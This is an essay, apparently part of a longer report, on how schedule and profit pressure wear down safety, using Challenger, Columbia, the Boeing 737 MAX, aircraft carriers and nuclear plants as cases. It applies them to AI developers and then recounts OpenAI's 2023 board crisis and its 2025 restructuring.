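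### Drift towards the safety boundary

*Risk management in a dynamic society* (Rasmussen, 1997) attributes accidents to the ordinary pressures of work. It describes employees as moving within a space that has three boundaries. Crossing the first bankrupts the company, crossing the second overloads the employees, and crossing the third leads to an accident. Managers push everybody away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and employees move away from overwork by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to bring employees closer to an accident.

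The accident boundary is also the hardest to see. A company soon notices when it is losing money, and its staff know when they are exhausted. But hazardous systems have several layers of protection, so when one fails, there is usually no accident. Suppose a plant has three independent safeguards, each failing one time in a hundred. The chance that all three fail is one in a million. If two have lapsed without anyone noticing, the chance rises to one in a hundred, yet on most days the plant looks as safe as before. Rasmussen therefore expects layered defences to decay whenever the pressure to cut costs dominates.

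Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Separate departments had made decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking. Each was trying to save money in its own area, and none could see what the others had given up. Rasmussen thinks another mistake would probably have sunk the ferry later if the last one hadn't.

He is sceptical of the usual remedies, because people who get a wider safety margin tend to use it up, and a safety campaign works only as long as somebody keeps pushing it. He puts more hope in making the boundary visible, so that people know how close they are to it and can learn to cope near it.

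*Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces this drift. The simulation starts from Rasmussen's assumptions, so it shows that his account is consistent but not that real organisations behave this way. Accident reports are better evidence, though investigators who know about a disaster will find drift more easily than they would have before it happened.

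### Challenger and Columbia

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Cold had stiffened a rubber O-ring meant to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas leaked past it. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). The coldest launch so far had been at that temperature, and it had also had the worst leak. The forecast was for a night below freezing.

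NASA's booster managers objected to Thiokol's advice to delay the launch, and one asked whether the company wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then conferred privately, and one told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company withdrew its advice. The officials with the final say over the launch never heard about the argument.

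The engineers' case against launching looked weak because their charts showed only the flights with O-ring damage, some of which had taken place in warm weather. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident looked at all the flights and found damage on 3 of the 20 at 66°F or above, and on all 4 of the colder ones. This data was available before the launch, but NASA's managers had asked the engineers to prove that launching was unsafe, when normally a contractor had to prove that it was safe.

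The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to the schedule. The designers had predicted that gas would not erode the O-rings at all. When engineers found erosion after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they ran tests, concluded that the ring would still have sealed, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. Later damage then looked normal because they had seen something like it before. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, the gradual acceptance of a warning sign because it has not yet led to disaster. The people involved mostly followed NASA's rules, and schedule pressure had become part of what they considered reasonable engineering.

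Vaughan's account is more worrying than the story about reckless managers, since replacing the managers wouldn't have fixed the problem. It also explains why success is a poor guide to safety. All 24 earlier shuttle flights had returned safely, but a shuttle with a 12 percent risk of disaster on every flight would still have about a one in twenty chance of surviving 24 flights. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, found that NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at around 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights.

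The second shuttle lost, Columbia, broke up on its way home on 1 February 2003. A piece of insulating foam had fallen off the fuel tank during launch and made a hole in the left wing. The design rules didn't allow any foam to hit the shuttle, but foam had come off on most flights, and managers had started treating it as a maintenance problem. Engineers who wanted pictures of the wing while Columbia was in orbit couldn't get them, because once again they had to show that something was wrong before anyone would help them find out.

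The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported in August 2003 that politics, budgets, schedule pressure and complacency among managers had all played a part in the loss of the shuttle, according to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* (2003). NASA had promised Congress that it would launch a section of the International Space Station on 19 February 2004. SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster* recounts that employees told the board how much the date was on their minds. NASA headquarters had distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. The shuttle programme had already lost 40 percent of its budget and workforce in the 1990s, Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

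The board's main organisational remedy was an independent technical authority. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." In the executive summary published by Spaceflight Now, the board wanted the authority to have complete control over technical requirements and over waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. It also wanted NASA headquarters to fund the authority directly and give it no responsibility for cost or schedule. A manager who must meet a launch date will be tempted to grant waivers.

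NASA set up a new safety office after Challenger, but the office had no direct authority over the shuttle programme, and 17 years later the same pattern had returned. The board doubted that renewed vigilance would keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years, a doubt consistent with Rasmussen's view of safety campaigns.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing's case is closer than NASA's to the race between AI companies, because Boeing had a competitor and NASA's shuttle program did not. Airbus was selling a new fuel-efficient airliner, the A320neo, and Boeing responded with the 737 MAX, an update of an aircraft that regulators had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines, which made it less stable in some conditions. Boeing corrected for this with software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and faulty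 readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, and 346 people died.

The most detailed account of the pressure on Boeing is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Its conclusions are harsh, but much of its evidence comes from Boeing's own emails, minutes and presentations.

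Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which would make the aircraft cheaper for airlines. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required such training. Boeing therefore had a reason to avoid anything that made the MAX look new. In June 2013, employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". The same year, an engineer suggested a backup airspeed indicator that Boeing already used on its 787. Managers rejected it because of its cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

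In March 2016, Boeing gave MCAS more power over the aircraft. Within hours, it asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed didn't know about the added power. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the two steps.

Boeing aimed to avoid simulator training from the beginning, which gave employees a reason to play down each new feature. This differs somewhat from the drift that Rasmussen described, because nobody had to wear down Boeing's standards gradually.

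The FAA relied on Boeing employees, known as authorized representatives, to check the aircraft on its behalf. More than 520 people took part in a Boeing survey of this group in November 2016. Of the representatives who responded, 39 percent said they had felt "undue pressure", and four fifths of those had felt it more than once. When the committee asked about the survey, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, pointed out that 97 percent understood the process for reporting pressure. But 29 percent worried about what would happen to them if they reported it.

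The survey measures what people felt, not how often pressure changed a technical decision, and those with a complaint may have been more likely to answer. But the committee documented important concerns that never reached the FAA. In 2016, a representative questioned how pilots would cope if MCAS activated repeatedly and how faulty sensor data would affect it. Colleagues did not address these concerns properly, and the representative did not report them to the FAA.

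Boeing's factory had similar trouble. Senior managers of the MAX programme kept a countdown clock in their conference room, which one of them called an "excitement generator". In July 2018, Ed Pierson, a supervisor at the plant in Renton, near Seattle, told the head of the 737 programme that the military would halt production over safety problems like the plant's. According to Pierson, the programme head replied that the military is not a profit-making organisation. When Renton workers asked for a pause to catch up with tens of thousands of overdue jobs, managers refused because of the effect on suppliers, airlines and the share price. Pierson wrote to every member of Boeing's board in February 2019 but got no answer. The second aircraft crashed less than three weeks after he wrote.

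The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the factory's problems contributed to either crash. Pierson was right that Boeing put the schedule first, but as far as anyone knows, the fatal mistakes were in the design. Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were also inadequate, because they allowed a company to sell an aircraft that one bad sensor could bring down.

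### Stopping work on an aircraft carrier

Researchers from Berkeley went to sea with the US Navy in the 1980s to find out why its aircraft carriers had so few accidents. Carriers launch and land jets on a short, moving deck covered in fuel and weapons, with a crew of mostly inexperienced 20-year-olds. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that a strict military hierarchy becomes surprisingly flat during flight operations. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck must stop operations immediately, without asking a superior, if something looks dangerous. The Navy may criticise his judgement later but doesn't punish him for being wrong. If he was right, his superiors often congratulate him in public.

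The crew also check each other constantly. For every landing, sailors must adjust four machines that control the cables which stop the aircraft, and up to a dozen people may be listening. By April 1987, the carrier Enterprise had completed 250,000 landings, or about a million of these adjustments, without a recorded error that led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members thought there had been six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. Units normally work below their full capacity, so that one can take over if another fails. Even high turnover protects the crew from complacency, because it forces them to keep training and questioning the routine.

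During training, the safety standard stayed fixed, and the crew used whatever time they had to become faster and more capable. Boeing instead kept the schedule and the limit on pilot training fixed and fitted everything else, including safety, around them.

Pressure affects aircraft carriers too. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's training to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. The risks were visibly higher and morale suffered. Rochlin and colleagues warned that a "can-do" organisation is reluctant to admit that it isn't ready.

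Their study was friendly to the Navy, which hosted them, and the figures leave out mistakes that somebody corrected in time. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the early research on such organisations looked at subunits, which don't necessarily represent the whole. A flight deck can be excellent while the rest of the ship, or the Navy, is not. An AI company could likewise have a careful safety team without being careful as a whole.

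### Nuclear plants as hostages of each other

The US nuclear industry had to organise safety across dozens of companies. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down after a valve stuck open and the operators misunderstood what was happening. A similar accident had begun at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in 1977, without serious damage, but the lesson had never reached the operators at Three Mile Island. Later in 1979, the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect their plants and spread such lessons.

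About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes staff from other companies' plants. The team grades the plant, and INPO shares the grades privately with the industry's chief executives. The political scientist Joseph Rees described the system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the utilities' belief that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them, which gave each utility a selfish reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

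Nuclear utilities also have a financial stake in one another's safety. They jointly own an insurer that requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. Since 1975, federal law has also required every reactor owner to contribute if an accident at any plant costs more than that plant's own insurance covers.

Peer pressure alone was sometimes too weak. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner did not fix the problems. The federal regulator closed the plant in 1987 after it learned that operators were sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's president resigned. Rees's account suggests that INPO's private criticism influenced owners partly because the government could shut a plant down.

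Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the decades after INPO's founding, and no US plant has had another accident on the scale of Three Mile Island. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the government tightened its rules at the same time. The system has also missed problems like the one at Davis-Besse, where workers discovered in 2002 that acid had eaten a hole almost through the reactor's lid. The owner had persuaded the regulator to let it postpone an inspection by several weeks, partly to avoid the expense of an early shutdown.

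### Whether good organisations can prevent every disaster

The Berkeley researchers and their successors are often called the high-reliability school. A high-reliability organisation runs hazardous operations with very few serious accidents, and the school's members think others can learn how. The sociologist Charles Perrow was much less hopeful, arguing in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in.

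Perrow's theory implies that extra safeguards can backfire by making a system more complex. In 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose, blocked the coolant and caused part of the fuel to melt. Perrow also thought that complex, tightly coupled systems make impossible demands on their managers, because complexity requires people on the spot to improvise while tight coupling requires strict central control. Rochlin and colleagues cite Perrow and offer aircraft carriers as an exception. Their crews seem to avoid this dilemma by switching between hierarchy and teamwork as the situation demands.

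Scott Sagan, a political scientist, compared the theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) by studying the safety of US nuclear weapons. This was a hard test for Perrow's theory, since there had been no accidental nuclear war. But Sagan found many close calls. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing a fence for an intruder and raised the alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, a wiring fault set off the wrong alarm, and pilots headed for the runway in nuclear-armed fighters, thinking that war had begun. An officer stopped them in time. Sagan also found that military organisations had played down such incidents to protect themselves, and so had learned less from them. He concluded that Perrow's theory fitted the record better.

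Close calls alone don't settle the argument. Somebody stopped the fighters, which the high-reliability school can count as a success and Perrow's side can call luck. It would help to know how many safeguards were still working each time, but organisations seldom record this.

The number of trials also matters. After a million cable adjustments, the Navy has a good idea of how often they go wrong. Nobody has a comparable record for nuclear crises, so decades without an accidental war are compatible with a fairly high risk in each crisis. Commercial flying is complex and often tightly coupled, yet it became much safer in the two decades before the MAX crashes, which counts against the bleakest reading of Perrow. But airlines and regulators learned from many crashes during that time. The high-reliability school's best evidence comes from work where people can practise often and survive their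 mistakes, and Perrow's warning is more serious where they can't.

### What to look for in an organisation

These cases suggest six features that might help an organisation withstand production pressure.

| Feature | What to ask | Evidence from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop work | Can junior staff halt something dangerous, and keep their standing if they were wrong? | Deck crew can stop flights; Boeing's managers refused to pause the Renton line |
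| Safety judgement independent of schedule | Who pays the people who judge safety, and who can overrule them? | The shuttle programme could waive its own requirements |
| Bad news that reaches the top | Do the people with the final say hear objections, and do they respond? | Thiokol's advice never reached NASA's top launch officials; Boeing's board didn't answer Pierson |
| Slack in time and money | Can the organisation afford a delay? | Carrier units work below capacity; the shuttle programme lost 40 percent of its budget |
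| Outside inspection with consequences | What happens after a bad report? | INPO's grades affect premiums, and the government can close a plant |
| Shared liability among rivals | Does one company's accident cost the others anything? | All reactor owners may have to pay for one owner's accident |

The evidence for the list is only suggestive. These organisations were not chosen at random, and most had several of the features or lacked several, so the cases can't show how much each feature contributes. They do suggest that some features are of little use alone. Pierson got his message to the board, but no one there acted on it, and a right to stop work won't last long in a company that can't withstand the delay.

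### Where AI companies differ

Several authors have compared AI with these industries, but the comparison has limits. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) uses Challenger as a warning, but also points out that rockets and reactors rest on well-understood science, while AI does not. Thiokol's engineers could at least argue about a temperature, whereas AI developers often don't know which measurement would show that a model is becoming dangerous. This makes it hard to follow Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible.

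The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich argued in 2018 that any organisation using AI for high-risk work needs to be a high-reliability organisation. This standard is sensible for a hospital or an air force but harder for an AI developer to meet. Carrier crews repeat the same landing hundreds of thousands of times, whereas a frontier developer trains only a few leading models a year. Each model can do things the last one couldn't, so staff get little practice with any particular danger. Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who applied Perrow's theory to AI the same year, expected AI systems to have normal accidents because they are opaque and closely connected with other systems. Even a well-run developer can't foresee everything its customers will connect a model to.

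The nuclear comparison is also imperfect. In 1979 most US utilities were regional monopolies, so a company could tell its neighbours about a mistake without losing customers to them. AI developers sell to the same customers, and explaining what went wrong with a model might reveal how they built it. Trout's proposal for a mutual insurer owned by AI developers would recreate part of what the utilities have. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with lasting, employee-like access to a developer, could do some of INPO's work, but they would need the kind of backing that INPO gets from insurers and a regulator.

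AI companies may also depend less on each other's good behaviour than reactor owners do. A catastrophe would probably hurt them all, but a smaller failure can help a rival, as when users left ChatGPT for Claude in early 2026. AI companies also lose more by stopping. A sailor who halts flight operations usually delays the ship by a few minutes, while an employee who halts the training of a new model could make the company lose its lead.

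## OpenAI's nonprofit board under pressure from staff and investors, 2023 to 2025

When OpenAI first took money from investors in 2019, its leaders wanted someone in charge who could still refuse investors' demands. They put the new company under the control of a nonprofit whose directors had no duty to make a profit for anyone. In November 2023, those directors used their strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Five days later he was back, and most of the directors were leaving. OpenAI then began changing the structure that had allowed them to dismiss him.

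### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI started in 2015 as a research lab funded by donations. It raised $137 million in cash, less than a third of it from Elon Musk, according to OpenAI (2024). By 2019 its leaders thought they would need around $10 billion to build AGI, far more than donors would give. They set up a company that could take investors' money but limited how much those investors could earn.

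OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, and expected lower caps in later rounds. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. If an early investor put in $10 million and the stake earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would get $2 billion. The cap would have no effect if OpenAI were only moderately successful, but if it built AGI and earned trillions, most of the money could go to the nonprofit.

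The nonprofit's directors controlled the company, and their legal duty was to the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The operating agreement warned investors that the company had no obligation to make a profit, and that they would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". Only a minority of directors could hold a stake in the company, and those who did couldn't vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion according to Fortune (2024), had no seat on the board.

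OpenAI's nonprofit structure was stricter than a public benefit corporation's, because the directors could always put the mission first. But they relied on investors for money, on Microsoft for computing power, and on a few hundred employees to build the models. Many of those employees also had a share in the profits.

### Five days in November 2023

Three directors left the board during 2023, and the others did not replace them. That left Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders: Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Together, Sutskever and the outsiders had four of the six votes.

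The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November. It wrote in its announcement (OpenAI, 2023) that his lack of candour was "hindering its ability to exercise its responsibilities", but gave no examples. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as chairman, expecting him to stay on as an employee, but he quit the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023) relays a report that three more people left that evening, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft had learned of the decision only minutes before everyone else.

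Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to take Altman back. OpenAI's chief operating officer told staff that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's finances or safety practices. As an alternative to reinstating Altman, the directors asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei about leading OpenAI and merging the two companies, but he declined. On Sunday night they appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive in place of Murati. Within hours, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at Microsoft.

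On Monday, employees published a letter that told the directors to resign and reinstate Altman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had assured them that it had jobs for everyone. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Murati and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now said he regretted it.

Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value at the start of the year, and the sale would collapse if the company fell apart. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, later told California's attorney general that employees surely valued Altman's leadership but also had a material interest in the sale. Sacra's *OpenAI governance by force*, a research report for investors, calculates that backers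 who had bought in at a $1 billion valuation had made 86 times their money on paper, including Khosla Ventures, whose $50 million investment had become $4.3 billion.

The directors gave in late on 21 November, and Altman's return was public by the next morning. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo kept his seat (The Letter Two, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Resumes Board Role Amid New Appointments, Probe Conclusion*, 2024). Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman, and the former US treasury secretary Larry Summers joined him. Microsoft soon got a nonvoting observer on the board. As concessions to the departing directors, Altman and Brockman initially stayed off the board, and Altman agreed to an investigation of his conduct.

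### What the directors had and had not been told

Toner explained the decision in a podcast interview in May 2024. She said that Altman had withheld information from the board for years and had sometimes lied to it. By her account, the directors had learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT, and Altman had not told them that he owned OpenAI's start-up investment fund. She said he had also given them inaccurate information about safety procedures several times, and had tried to push her off the board by telling other directors things that weren't true. In October 2023, two executives brought the directors further complaints, with documents.

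Some of these examples are weaker than they sound. ChatGPT was a new way to use a kind of model OpenAI already offered, and the company's staff did not expect it to become a sensation, so they may not have thought the board needed to know. OpenAI said Altman held the fund temporarily and had no financial interest in it.

The complaint about safety is more serious. According to the journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 account, Altman told the directors in late 2022 that a safety panel had approved three contested features of GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one.

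Sutskever described his part in Altman's removal in an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He had written a 52-page memo for the three outside directors, in which he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. He had been thinking about the removal for at least a year. He kept the memo from Altman because he feared that Altman would make the problems disappear. Much of his evidence came from Murati, and he had not checked all of it with the other people involved. He thought the board had rushed the process because it was inexperienced.

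The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm held dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. WilmerHale found that the directors' public statement had been accurate and that they had acted within their "broad discretion", but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had moved quickly, without conducting a full inquiry, warning important partners or letting Altman respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company.

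The summary also lists matters that did not prompt the decision, including product safety, the pace of development, finances, and statements to investors, customers or business partners. The list omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about. Their complaint was also related to safety, because directors can't oversee safety reviews if they can't trust what they hear about them. OpenAI never published the full report. WilmerHale worked for a committee of Taylor and Summers, who had joined the board in the deal that brought Altman back.

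The two sides argued again in The Economist in May 2024. Toner and McCauley wrote that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" and asked governments to regulate AI companies. Taylor and Summers rejected their account and wrote that they had found Altman forthcoming and collegial during six months of almost daily contact.

The directors' decision to dismiss Altman is easier to defend than the way they carried it out. A board that thinks its chief executive misleads it can't do its job, and even OpenAI's own investigators agreed that the directors were entitled to act. They also did more than Boeing's directors, who left Ed Pierson's warning unanswered. But the four directors, with a partly second-hand memo and no successor who wanted the job on their terms, dismissed a popular chief executive during a share sale. By their own standard, they did worse than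 if they had done nothing, because they lost their seats and Altman returned in a stronger position.

### Why legal authority was not enough

During those five days, nobody seriously disputed the board's legal right to dismiss Altman. The directors could have refused to reinstate him, but the company would have been left with hardly any staff.

Employees could make this threat because they could leave together. A researcher who resigns alone gives up valuable shares and does the company little harm. But if 700 people are about to resign, the shares may soon be worthless anyway, so there is no benefit in being the last to leave. Bank runs work the same way, because people have reason to withdraw their money once they expect others to. Employees could see from the letter how many colleagues had signed, and Microsoft's offer removed most of the risk of leaving.

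Still, the letter doesn't prove that 700 people would have left. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", and signing carried little risk, especially once most of their colleagues had signed. Some probably signed out of loyalty, some for the money, and some because they didn't want to stand out. The directors had a few days to guess how many would actually resign, and if they guessed too low, there would be no company left to govern.

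Microsoft's position made the threat more credible. It owned the data centres OpenAI used and had a licence to OpenAI's existing technology, so Altman's team could have continued their work at Microsoft with less interruption than at a start-up. Sacra calls Microsoft the most influential stakeholder in OpenAI, despite its having only a minority stake and no seat on the nonprofit's board. The directors had no comparable source of chips or money.

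The third weakness was the directors' silence. Toner said they had kept their plans secret because Altman would have done everything he could to stop them. She may well be right, but the secrecy meant that employees, investors and Microsoft learned of the accusation against Altman and his firing at the same time. The directors then gave hardly any reasons, partly to protect the executives who had confided in them. Even Shear reportedly wanted to see evidence. Because the board explained so little, Altman's supporters could offer their own explanations all weekend.

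It's hard to know whether more openness would have saved the board. It might have won over employees who cared about the safety reviews, but an employee who stood to sell shares for a million dollars might not have changed sides over a start-up fund.

The board and staff also disagreed about what the board was there to protect. Sutskever testified that executives had told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman, and that Toner had replied that this could be consistent with the mission. The letter's signatories quoted a similar remark with outrage. But under the OpenAI Charter, as quoted in Not For Private Gain, the mission is also fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome." A director could sincerely conclude that humanity would be better off if somebody else built AGI. The board needed the employees, though, and an employee with most of their savings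 in OpenAI would find this conclusion much harder to accept.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

Altman told interviewers in early 2024 that he wanted a structure that could withstand more pressure. The new board added a whistleblower hotline, a stricter conflict-of-interest policy and three directors with experience at large organisations. Altman rejoined the board in March. One of the new directors, Fidji Simo, later joined OpenAI's management.

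On 27 December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn the company into a public benefit corporation that would have ordinary shares and would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would no longer control the company. It would get shares and a staff of its own, and would spend its money on health care, education and science.

OpenAI wanted to restructure mainly to raise money. It wrote that it needed more capital than it had imagined and that investors, at this scale, wanted "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also complained that the existing structure did not let the board directly consider the interests of the people financing the mission. That was true, and the structure had been designed that way in 2019.

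Some of the investors' money depended on OpenAI restructuring. In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, and the investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't restructure within two years. In March 2025 SoftBank led a round of up to $40 billion, but disclosed that the total could drop to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't finish restructuring by the end of the year. The board therefore risked losing up to $20 billion in funding if it kept the old structure.

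Former staff were quick to object, including Miles Brundage, who had led OpenAI's policy research and saw "red flags", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's pivot to "public benefit" model draws criticism from former executives* (2024). He worried that having a rich nonprofit alongside it would make it easier for the company to behave like any other. In February 2025, Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, offered $97.4 billion for the assets the nonprofit controlled. The board refused, but the offer made it harder to argue that the nonprofit's control was worth little. In April, Not For Private Gain's open letter, signed by former employees and others, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in charge.

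### The retreat of May 2025

The attorneys general mattered more than the other critics because they could go to court. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware's attorney general represents the intended beneficiaries of such a nonprofit. For OpenAI, that means all of humanity, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired an investment bank to assess the terms. Her California counterpart, Rob Bonta, supervises charities with assets in his state.

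On 5 May 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. Taylor wrote that the board decided this after hearing from civic leaders and holding "constructive dialogue" with the two attorneys general. The Delaware Department of Justice more bluntly credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

OpenAI kept the rest of the plan. The company would still become a public benefit corporation and remove the caps on investors' returns. Altman wrote to employees that the caps had made sense "when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but no longer did in a world with many good AGI companies.

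Competition is a weaker reason to remove the profit caps than it seems. If many companies compete, none of them should earn 100 times its investors' money, so the caps would cost investors nothing. Investors would want to remove them only if they thought returns might get that high. By Sacra's figures, the earliest investors had already made 86 times their money on paper in 2023, and OpenAI's valuation had more than tripled since then. OpenAI had also loosened the caps before. The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025, which would double them in about four years. Altman's better argument was that he expected to need hundreds of billions of dollars, and few investors would put in so much on terms that no rival imposed.

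Some critics kept trying to stop the change. In a letter to Bonta on 15 May, OpenAI (2025) insisted that it was complying with the law and would continue to, and noted that Musk was already making many of the same arguments in court.

### What the foundation kept

OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the company became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Our structure* gives the foundation's stake as 26 percent, worth about $130 billion, which implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 percent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years.

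| | Design of 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Result of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the company's directors | The nonprofit controls the company | The nonprofit loses control | The foundation alone |
| Investors' returns | Capped | Uncapped | Uncapped |
| The nonprofit's share of the gains | Everything above the caps | Ordinary shares | 26 percent, plus the warrant |
| What the company's directors must consider | The mission first | The mission and shareholders' interests | Only the mission on safety and security, both otherwise |

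The nonprofit gave up a claim on almost everything OpenAI might earn in the most extreme case, in exchange for about a quarter of the company's value in every case. This was probably a good trade unless AGI produces enormous profits, in which case the nonprofit will own far less than it would have under the old design. The nonprofit also has money it can use now. In *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), the board's chairman promised $25 billion for curing diseases and protecting society against risks from AI.

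The foundation holds Class N shares, which let it appoint and remove the company's directors. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists other decisions that need the foundation's written approval, such as changing the company's mission or selling most of its business. The foundation's board could decide on its own to give up the Class N shares.

The most important safeguard is the foundation's Safety and Security Committee. It oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models, and it can halt a release even when OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit it. A contract between the foundation and the company gives it a right to approve safety decisions. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive.

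When the company's directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only the mission and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders". This rule is unusually strong for a company worth $500 billion, but the memorandum doesn't define a safety issue. Suppose the directors have to choose between releasing a model in March and testing it until May. They must ignore the cost of waiting if they treat this as a safety question, but weigh it if they treat it as a product decision. The rule's effect therefore depends largely on whether Kolter's committee insists that such choices belong to it.

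Jennings and Bonta also wanted ways to check on OpenAI:

- The foundation must tell California at least 21 days before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or a loss of its right to appoint directors.
- Bonta's office can hire experts to examine such a change, and the foundation has to pay them.
- Senior managers must be available to meet the office every quarter, and members of one of the foundation's committees twice a year.
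- Within a year, a second foundation director had to leave the company's board or stay off it.
- The company has to report publicly every year on its progress towards the mission.

Three weeks' notice would give Bonta time to go to court before a change took effect, though it wouldn't give him a veto. The company also has to keep publishing the OpenAI Charter as a description of the principles it will follow. That may be why the Charter stayed on the company's website after Altman's 2026 principles left out the promise to stand aside for a rival.

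OpenAI's board also lost the power to keep AGI from Microsoft, the company's largest outside shareholder, by declaring that it had arrived. Microsoft's licence had not covered AGI, and the board had decided when a system counted as AGI. Under the October 2025 contract, an independent panel has to confirm that a system is AGI, and Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models until 2032 whether or not they reach AGI. Microsoft also gave up its exclusive position as OpenAI's cloud provider, which makes it easier for OpenAI to get computing power elsewhere, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services, as Fortune (2025) reported.

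### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, an OpenAI co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit and had enriched themselves. He wanted the court to remove Altman and undo the restructuring. Undoing it would have left OpenAI without the legal form its investors had demanded. He also wanted up to $134 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026).

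OpenAI replied that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that he had once proposed a for-profit company himself, provided that he controlled it. It also argued that it had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind. Musk had a commercial interest in the dispute, since he had founded a rival, xAI, in 2023.

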